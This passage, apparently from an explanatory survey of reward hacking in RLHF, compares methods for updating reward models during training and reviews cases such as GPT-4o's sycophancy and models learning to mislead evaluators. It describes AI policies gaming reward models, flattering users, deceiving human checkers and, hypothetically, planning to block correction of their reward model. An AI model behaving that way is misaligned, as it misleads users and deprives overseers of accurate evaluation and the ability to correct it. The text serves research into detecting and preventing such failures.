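| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Perfect early stopping would have achieved part of this gain. In counselling, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have raised its score from 3.39 to 3.69, two-thirds of the way to Dynalize's late average. But Dynalize's best score was even higher, so the penalties did more than limit a late decline. Both Dynalize policies still finished slightly below their peaks.

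The policies from ordinary training had become repetitive. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It grew similarly under Dynalize until the proposer wrote a penalty that explicitly covered such openings. In the other task, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of ordinary training, whatever the prompt.

A careful rater would immediately mark down the padded answer in earlier examples. These habits are harder to catch, because a single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless and a rater comparing two replies has no reason to object to it. The problem is the repetition across replies. Dynalize's proposer can detect it because it reads 32 responses together, whereas a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot.

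The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling penalties covered faults such as asking several questions at once, offering a list of options, and explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient had not asked. The story penalties covered faults such as stakes that grow to cosmic scale and villains who change sides after a short speech. At the end of ordinary training, over 90% of counselling replies to new conversations had at least one of the listed faults, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

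The habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The prompts in the story task came from a Reddit forum, and the share of reasoning passages that named the forum rose from 1% to 59% under ordinary training. The reasoning comes before the response and influences it, so rewarding a pattern in the response can also reinforce it in the reasoning.

Baldo and colleagues also tried training on longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it might have penalised repetition. But with the reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, whereas with Dynalize the benchmark score stayed high.

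About half of Dynalize's late advantage in counselling came from one of the five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. It scored 3.66 against 2.52 on that criterion and led by between 0.19 and 0.35 on each of the other four, so the benchmark also showed an improvement in clinical content, but a much smaller one.

The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the benchmark, so its ratings might have been biased towards a policy shaped by its own criticisms. The team had two other language models rate the counselling conversations again. Both rated Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. This makes a bias specific to GLM 5.2 unlikely in the counselling results, but the story results rely only on GLM 5.2's ratings. The ratings also don't show whether psychologists would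 prefer the new replies. Some penalties discourage reassurance or restating a patient's words, which are both ordinary parts of counselling in moderation.

Dynalize also adds computing time, because the judge must process every response. The proposer can describe an exploit only after the policy has started using it, so the method cannot prevent behaviour that would be unacceptable even once.

### Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits

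By the end of a run, Dynalize has produced a list of exploits and many responses that contain them. Correcting the reward model requires this material, so Baldo and colleagues used it to test such a correction directly in the counselling task.

For each prompt, they paired a preferred response, which triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model, with a response that triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 new comparisons, which they added to the original set of roughly 30,000. They then trained a new reward model on the combined data and used it to train a policy.

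The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a policy was trained on the new model alone, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept climbing. Adding Dynalize's penalties again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits in the new run as mostly different from the old ones, but several old faults reappear in the new list, including multiple questions in one reply, long restatements of what the patient had said, and menus of options. Among the new exploits, the policy sometimes ended a conversation with a word or two, such as "Night.", or asked how an exercise had felt before the patient had tried it. The retraining therefore left some known exploits still rewarded and did not prevent new ones.

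The abrupt replies may be a side effect of the correction. Many of the original penalties were for unnecessary length, so the rejected responses in the new comparisons were probably longer on average than the preferred ones. A reward model could fit those comparisons by learning to favour shorter responses. Baldo and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The result is strong evidence that one large batch of targeted comparisons may not be enough, but weaker evidence about further human feedback, because no person judged the new pairs. A language model identified the responses with faults, and good responses were chosen partly by their scores from the original reward model. If the proposer missed an exploit that appeared in 10% of all responses but in 30% of those scoring in the top quarter, the exploit would appear in preferred responses roughly three times as often as in rejected ones,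 and the new comparisons would reinforce it. A psychologist comparing the same responses might have rejected those containing the exploit.

The team also retrained the reward model only once and in one domain, and outsiders cannot examine the private conversations or the proprietary reward model. The counselling result is consistent with the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, in which the reward model became harder to exploit over several rounds but never immune. It does not show how a second or third round would have turned out, or whether human judgements would have worked better than automatic ones.

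Test accuracy barely changed, so the extra comparisons did not damage the reward model's predictions on the test set, but held-out accuracy does not measure exploitation.

### Giving the reward model the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues, at Beihang University, ByteDance and other institutions, try to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. In their example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

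A standard reward model computes its score from an internal summary of the text. Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, also gives it the final-layer states that the policy computed for the same text. These change as the policy changes, even when the text is identical, and they seem to differ between exploiting and normal responses. An added component picks out relevant information from the policy's states and produces a second summary. The score depends on a weighted average of the two:

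$$H_{\text{final}} = \omega(t)\,H_{\text{text}} + (1-\omega(t))\,H_{\text{policy}}$$

H_text is the original summary and H_policy is the one that includes the policy's states. The weight ω(t) starts at 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7 during training, so the reward model gradually relies more on the new information.

After each policy update, the software updates the reward model. It takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as preferred, and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term widens the differences between scores, because responses to the same prompt become more alike as training continues. The update changes only the added component and the final layer, so it takes little computation.

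The team tested R2M on chat and on summarising Reddit posts. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the policy's responses to reference responses. The chat figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and are corrected for length.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Policy's states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Updated on its own scores, without the policy's states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
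| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks, and in the chat task its responses were slightly shorter than those from ordinary training. When the team replaced the policy's states with random noise, the chat result fell to 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information. Using the Llama policy's states raised the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%.

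These results are hard to reconcile with the way R2M gets its labels. If an apology scores highest among the responses to a prompt, the software records it as preferred, and the update raises its score relative to the lowest-scoring response. Because the labels come from the reward model's own scores, they cannot contradict it as a person's labels could. The term that widens score differences has the same weakness, since it enlarges a gap whether the gap reflects quality or error.

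The summary results show that this danger is real. Updating the reward model on its own scores without the policy's states made the policy considerably worse than leaving the reward model frozen. Adding the states more than reversed the loss, but the experiments do not show why the same self-made labels then helped. The original reward model may have ranked most of the extreme pairs correctly, and the states may have helped it extend those rankings to closer cases. That would improve its average accuracy without correcting a consistent error such as rewarding apologies.

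Huang and colleagues also prove that the upper limit on average error is lower for R2M than for a standard reward model, provided that the combined states are at least partly aligned with ideal ones. R2M's actual error could still be higher, and the proof assumes the alignment that training is supposed to achieve. Huang and colleagues also cite R2M's higher rewards during training, but R2M produces those rewards itself, so they have the same weakness as any rising reward-model score. The paper uses the apology case only to illustrate the problem. A test would start with a reward model known to favour apologies and measure whether R2M reduced them.

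### Scoring criteria that change during training

Some developers replace the single learned score with a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. A language model, the grader, decides whether a response meets each criterion. If criterion k has weight w_k and the grader's verdict g_k is 1 or 0, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

A fixed rubric, like a frozen reward model, can have gaps, and a policy can mislead the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports responses containing self-praise, such as a claim that the advice that came next was the most relevant. The grader often accepted that the advice was relevant.

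Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria to the rubric while the policy trains. At each update, the current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model compares the responses in eight pairs and turns any important difference that the rubric does not cover into a new weighted criterion. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written ones before the reward is calculated.

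In one of their examples, the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion, with a weight of 9, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both get a reward of 1. If the comparison produces a new criterion, with a weight of 3, that the answer leaves out irrelevant facts, the first answer still gets 1 (12/12) but the second gets 0.75 (9/12), so training now favours the first.

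Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 everyday prompts and tested it on two public chat benchmarks. Each row after the first adds to the human-written rubric.

| Criteria | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
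| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing two responses produced more useful criteria than examining one, probably because a difference between responses is easier to notice than something missing from both. Comparisons with the previous policy raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 percentage points, but by only 2.4 after the correction for length, and a fixed list of general criteria did almost as well on the corrected measure. In a separate experiment on science and mathematics prompts, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 36.2% with the fixed rubric and 38.1% with comparisons against the previous policy.

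A theorem in the paper explains why adding criteria might help. It shows that the policy update from the current rubric differs from the update a complete rubric would give by an amount at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The theorem assumes that the existing criteria have the right weights and that the grader applies them correctly, so it doesn't cover self-praise that misleads the grader about an existing criterion.

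Both this method and Dynalize use a language model to find faults in the policy's recent responses. Dynalize looks for faults that a reward model favours across many prompts, and each penalty applies to every prompt until the policy stops triggering it. Each of Rezaei and colleagues' criteria applies to a single prompt, and the criteria can reward new strengths as well as discourage faults. A habit such as opening most replies with "Okay" would be easy to miss when comparing two answers to the same question, particularly if the control policy had already picked it up.

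Their experiments show better final policies but do not track whether a particular exploit appeared under the fixed rubric and disappeared under the revised one. Some of the new criteria target gaming, such as one against needless detail and long lists. The language model that writes the criteria must still recognise faults correctly, and no person checks its decisions before the policy trains on them.

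## When extra feedback fails or adds errors

Dynalize and the revised rubrics rely on a language model to find flaws in a policy's responses. People can do this instead, but their judgements correct a reward model only if they can tell a good response from one that just looks good.

### Faults that evaluators cannot see

Evaluators sometimes lack the information they need, as with the robot hand that hovered in front of its object. Casper and colleagues point out that the quality of a behaviour then depends on something the evaluators did not see, so a reward model fitted to their labels cannot capture that quality. Giving evaluators too little time can have a similar effect.

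Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They compared policies before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide. In the second, the policy wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and did not tell them which version of the policy had produced each output.

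For the questions, the team trained two policies, one on a reward model built from people's judgements of similar answers and the other on one built from general chat preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Passing these tests correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

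| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's, so carelessness does not explain the rise. The trained policy's programs were harder to read, so the students tended to write their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. On the reading task, the trained policies invented more convincing evidence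 and contradicted themselves less.

At these error rates, adding evaluators can increase errors. If each evaluator independently has a 70.2% chance of accepting a given wrong answer, a majority of three would accept it 79% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. At the rate before training, 46.7%, three evaluators would do slightly better than one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training set-up account for much of this. They examined the code for the reading task and found that neither reward model received the passage, so both could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues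 reran the training, each policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model, and got the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had ended at about 50% under the original set-up. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages alone therefore do not explain the original decline.

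The original team told Chandna and colleagues that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models, because real evaluators also work with limited information. But the people in the study had the passage, and the original paper did not mention that the reward models lacked it. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three policies and did not repeat the human study. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these policies therefore stands, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible, especially for future models.

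Both papers suggest that better information helps. In another experiment by Wen and colleagues, policies trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. When nobody can compute correctness, developers can give evaluators more help. A language model can critique the response, generate test cases, or split the task into parts that are easier to check. Two models can also debate the answer for the evaluator. Wen and colleagues caution that researchers have seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors, and name a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. A critique can point out an error the evaluator missed, but if the model writing it misses the error too, the critique may only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer.

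### How training narrows the feedback

Even an evaluator who never makes mistakes can compare only the responses that the policy produces. When people judge the current policy's responses, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines what people judge next. Casper and colleagues call the result "auto-induced distributional shift". Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate and become hard to correct, because the policy no longer produces the alternatives that would reveal them.

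Suppose a team starts with a reward model trained on another language model's answers. Their own policy writes 80% ordinary answers, 10% padded ones and 10% concise ones, and people prefer the concise ones. The reward model scores ordinary answers 0, padded ones 1 and concise ones −1. Each stage of training multiplies the probability of every answer by e to the power of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If nobody updates the reward model, the mixture changes as follows.

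| Stages of training | Ordinary | Padded | Concise | Pairs per 1,000 with a padded and an ordinary answer | Pairs per 1,000 with exactly one concise answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 160 | 180 |
| 1 | 72% | 25% | 3.3% | 354 | 64 |
| 3 | 28% | 71% | 0.18% | 406 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 0.004% | 97 | 0.09 |

The padding is easy to correct at every stage shown, and easiest around the third, but the low score for concise answers soon becomes almost impossible to correct. If people judged 1,000 pairs after the fifth stage, they would mark down the padding and training would bring back ordinary answers, but the reward model would probably still score concise answers at −1. Developers who saw the padding disappear might conclude they had repaired the reward model.

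One remedy is to collect comparisons early and keep them. A batch of 1,000 from the starting policy would include about 180 with one concise answer, and these would continue to support the score for concise answers after the policy stopped writing them. This is consistent with the four-round experiment described earlier, in which keeping every round's comparisons worked best. The old data must still have enough weight to affect the reward model, but Christiano and colleagues dropped old Atari labels so that they would not dominate.

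Developers can also sample responses from several sources, as Stiennon and colleagues did by including some from the starting model and some from human writers in each batch. This restores a missing contrast only if one of the sources produces it. Casper and colleagues recommend samples that are diverse, adversarial or uncertain, but regard defining diversity and selecting for it as an open problem.

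Long intervals between batches of labels let exploits spread, but if the intervals are too short, new labels mostly repeat what the reward model has already learned. Casper and colleagues class the whole problem as tractable, meaning that better versions of RLHF could address it.

Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about repeated updates, proposing that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking, not a measured result. In the four-round experiment, the gap between the reward model and its simulated evaluator narrowed, but that evaluator's judgements were correct by definition, so it could not share a blind spot with the reward model. The hypothesis is more plausible when the evaluator does share one.

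### Errors that arrive with the new feedback

Fresh feedback on a policy's own behaviour can still push it in the wrong direction. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

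A simple calculation shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose that the primary signal scores an honest answer at 2 and a flattering one at 0, while user ratings score them at 0 and 3. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

$$r_{\text{honest}} = 2(1-w), \qquad r_{\text{flattering}} = 3w$$

With w = 0.1, the honest answer scores 1.8 and the flattering answer scores 0.3. Raising w to 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.5 to 1. The order reverses when w rises above 0.4, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the weights it gives its signals.

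Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The user trial was a weak check because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also used in the new reward signal. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had described how training and evaluation tend to fail together when both rely on human approval. A policy that learns to please users at the expense of accuracy can score well on both.

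In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In its later account, it added that it would include sycophancy tests in its release process, allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics look good, and in some cases let volunteers try models early. These are mostly changes to how OpenAI checks its models. More ratings of the same kind would have made the reward model better at predicting which answers please users, just as more labels reinforced the reward pits in the Atari games.

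OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the update's other changes. User ratings also differ from the judgements of paid annotators who are given instructions. Chandna and colleagues make this distinction. They acknowledge that production systems have learned to mislead people, and they attribute this to optimising for feedback from users.

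A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a less harmful failure that was harder to fix, in which its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

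A reward signal meant to encourage the playful Nerdy personality also encouraged mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the signal tended to score responses with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was active, but during training mentions of the creatures also increased without it, at nearly the same relative rate.

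OpenAI attributes the habit to its training data as well as the reward. Some of the policy's responses from reinforcement learning were later used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more prone to the habit. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Lowering the reward for the habit would not have removed these examples, so the company also filtered the data. In the counselling experiment, retraining the reward model led to new exploits, whereas here an old error could persist in data that no longer depended on the reward.

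OpenAI does not say whether the personality signal was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the case may not involve poor generalisation from human judgements. It still shows how far a small reward error can spread through later training.

### Policies that plan against the reward model

In all these cases, people had time to notice the behaviour as it spread. They may not have that time with a policy that can plan. The argument for this assumes that human judgements are perfect but too expensive to use for every action, so a reward model must stand in for them, and that people keep updating it during training. It also assumes that the policy's only goal is to maximise the reward model's score. The argument then has four steps.

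1. The reward model is wrong about some situations unlike any in its training data.
2. The policy can predict the results of actions that it has never tried, so it can find plans that would reach those situations.
3. It chooses the plan with the highest predicted score, which may be high because of an error.
4. People can judge the plan only after the policy has carried it out, and by then it may have done serious harm.

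The third step is similar to a search done with image classifiers. When researchers search for the image that a classifier most strongly labels as a Dalmatian, they get a strange pattern instead of a picture of a dog. An extreme version of the plan would be to gain access to the reward model's parameters and search them directly for the highest-scoring outcome.

Internal planning differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in how quickly it leads to exploitation. In the earlier example, where 1% of responses were padded, a policy that learns by trial and error pads one response in a hundred at first, and the share rises gradually during training. A policy that compares 1,000 possible plans internally and acts on the highest-scoring one would choose an exploit more than 99.9% of the time from its first action.

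A planning policy might also predict that people will correct the reward model. The current reward model would give a lower score to a future in which people mark down the policy's current behaviour, so a plan that prevents the correction would score higher. This requires stronger assumptions, because the policy's objective must include rewards after the update and the policy must have some way to interfere with the update. A language model that gets a single score for a finished answer usually meets neither condition.

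Reward models may become accurate enough as they grow. In the gold-model experiments, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before true quality fell. But a planner can search everything within its reach, so the reward model must also be accurate far from its training data. Perfect accuracy may be unnecessary, since the highest-scoring plan could be slightly odd and still close to what people want, though nobody knows how close it would be.

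Developers could also restrict the planner with methods described earlier, such as penalising unfamiliar outcomes, using the lowest score from several reward models or keeping the policy close to known behaviour. The planner could still look for outcomes that the penalty misses or that all the reward models overrate, and tighter restrictions make planning less useful. Another option is to score the plan itself and penalise any search for flaws in the reward model, if someone can recognise such a search.

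Evidence on how readily current models find exploits is mixed. In coding experiments by the non-profit EleutherAI, described in *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to exploit flawed checks very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. In one run, measured exploitation rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. By contrast, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that some of the most capable models often reason about how their work is evaluated and deliberately take unwanted actions to raise their scores.

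The second finding supports the assumption that a model can plan to get a high score. It doesn't show that a model can predict where a learned reward model is wrong without trying anything, which is harder than noticing a weak test in a file it can read. This failure of online feedback is therefore a serious possibility for more capable policies, but it has not yet been established.

### Harm before the correction arrives

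The delay before a correction includes the time to notice a fault, judge it, retrain or replace the model, and deploy the new version. During training, a padded summary reaches no users, so the delay mainly wastes computing time. Once the model is in use, every hour of delay adds to the harm.

With GPT-4o, the delay was about five days. The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Restoring the old model ended the behaviour but could not undo any decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

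The delay with the goblins was much longer. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it did not seem alarming, and withdrew the Nerdy personality the following March. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against creature metaphors when it used the model in Codex, its coding tool. The harm in this case was slight.

Developers can usually undo damage to the policy by returning to an earlier version, as the restarts in the four-round experiment showed. They can also restore lost contrasts from old comparisons and filter bad examples out of the data, if they know where the problems are.

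Further feedback cannot undo what a policy has already done outside training, such as deleting someone's only copy of a file. To prevent such harm, people must judge a plan before the policy carries it out, as the simulated users did with hypothetical driving and navigation. If human judgements were perfect, as the argument about planning assumes, this would stop every harmful plan that people reviewed. But reviewing every plan is too expensive, so the developer must choose which plans people review, and they may never see a harmful plan that the reward model wrongly scores as safe.
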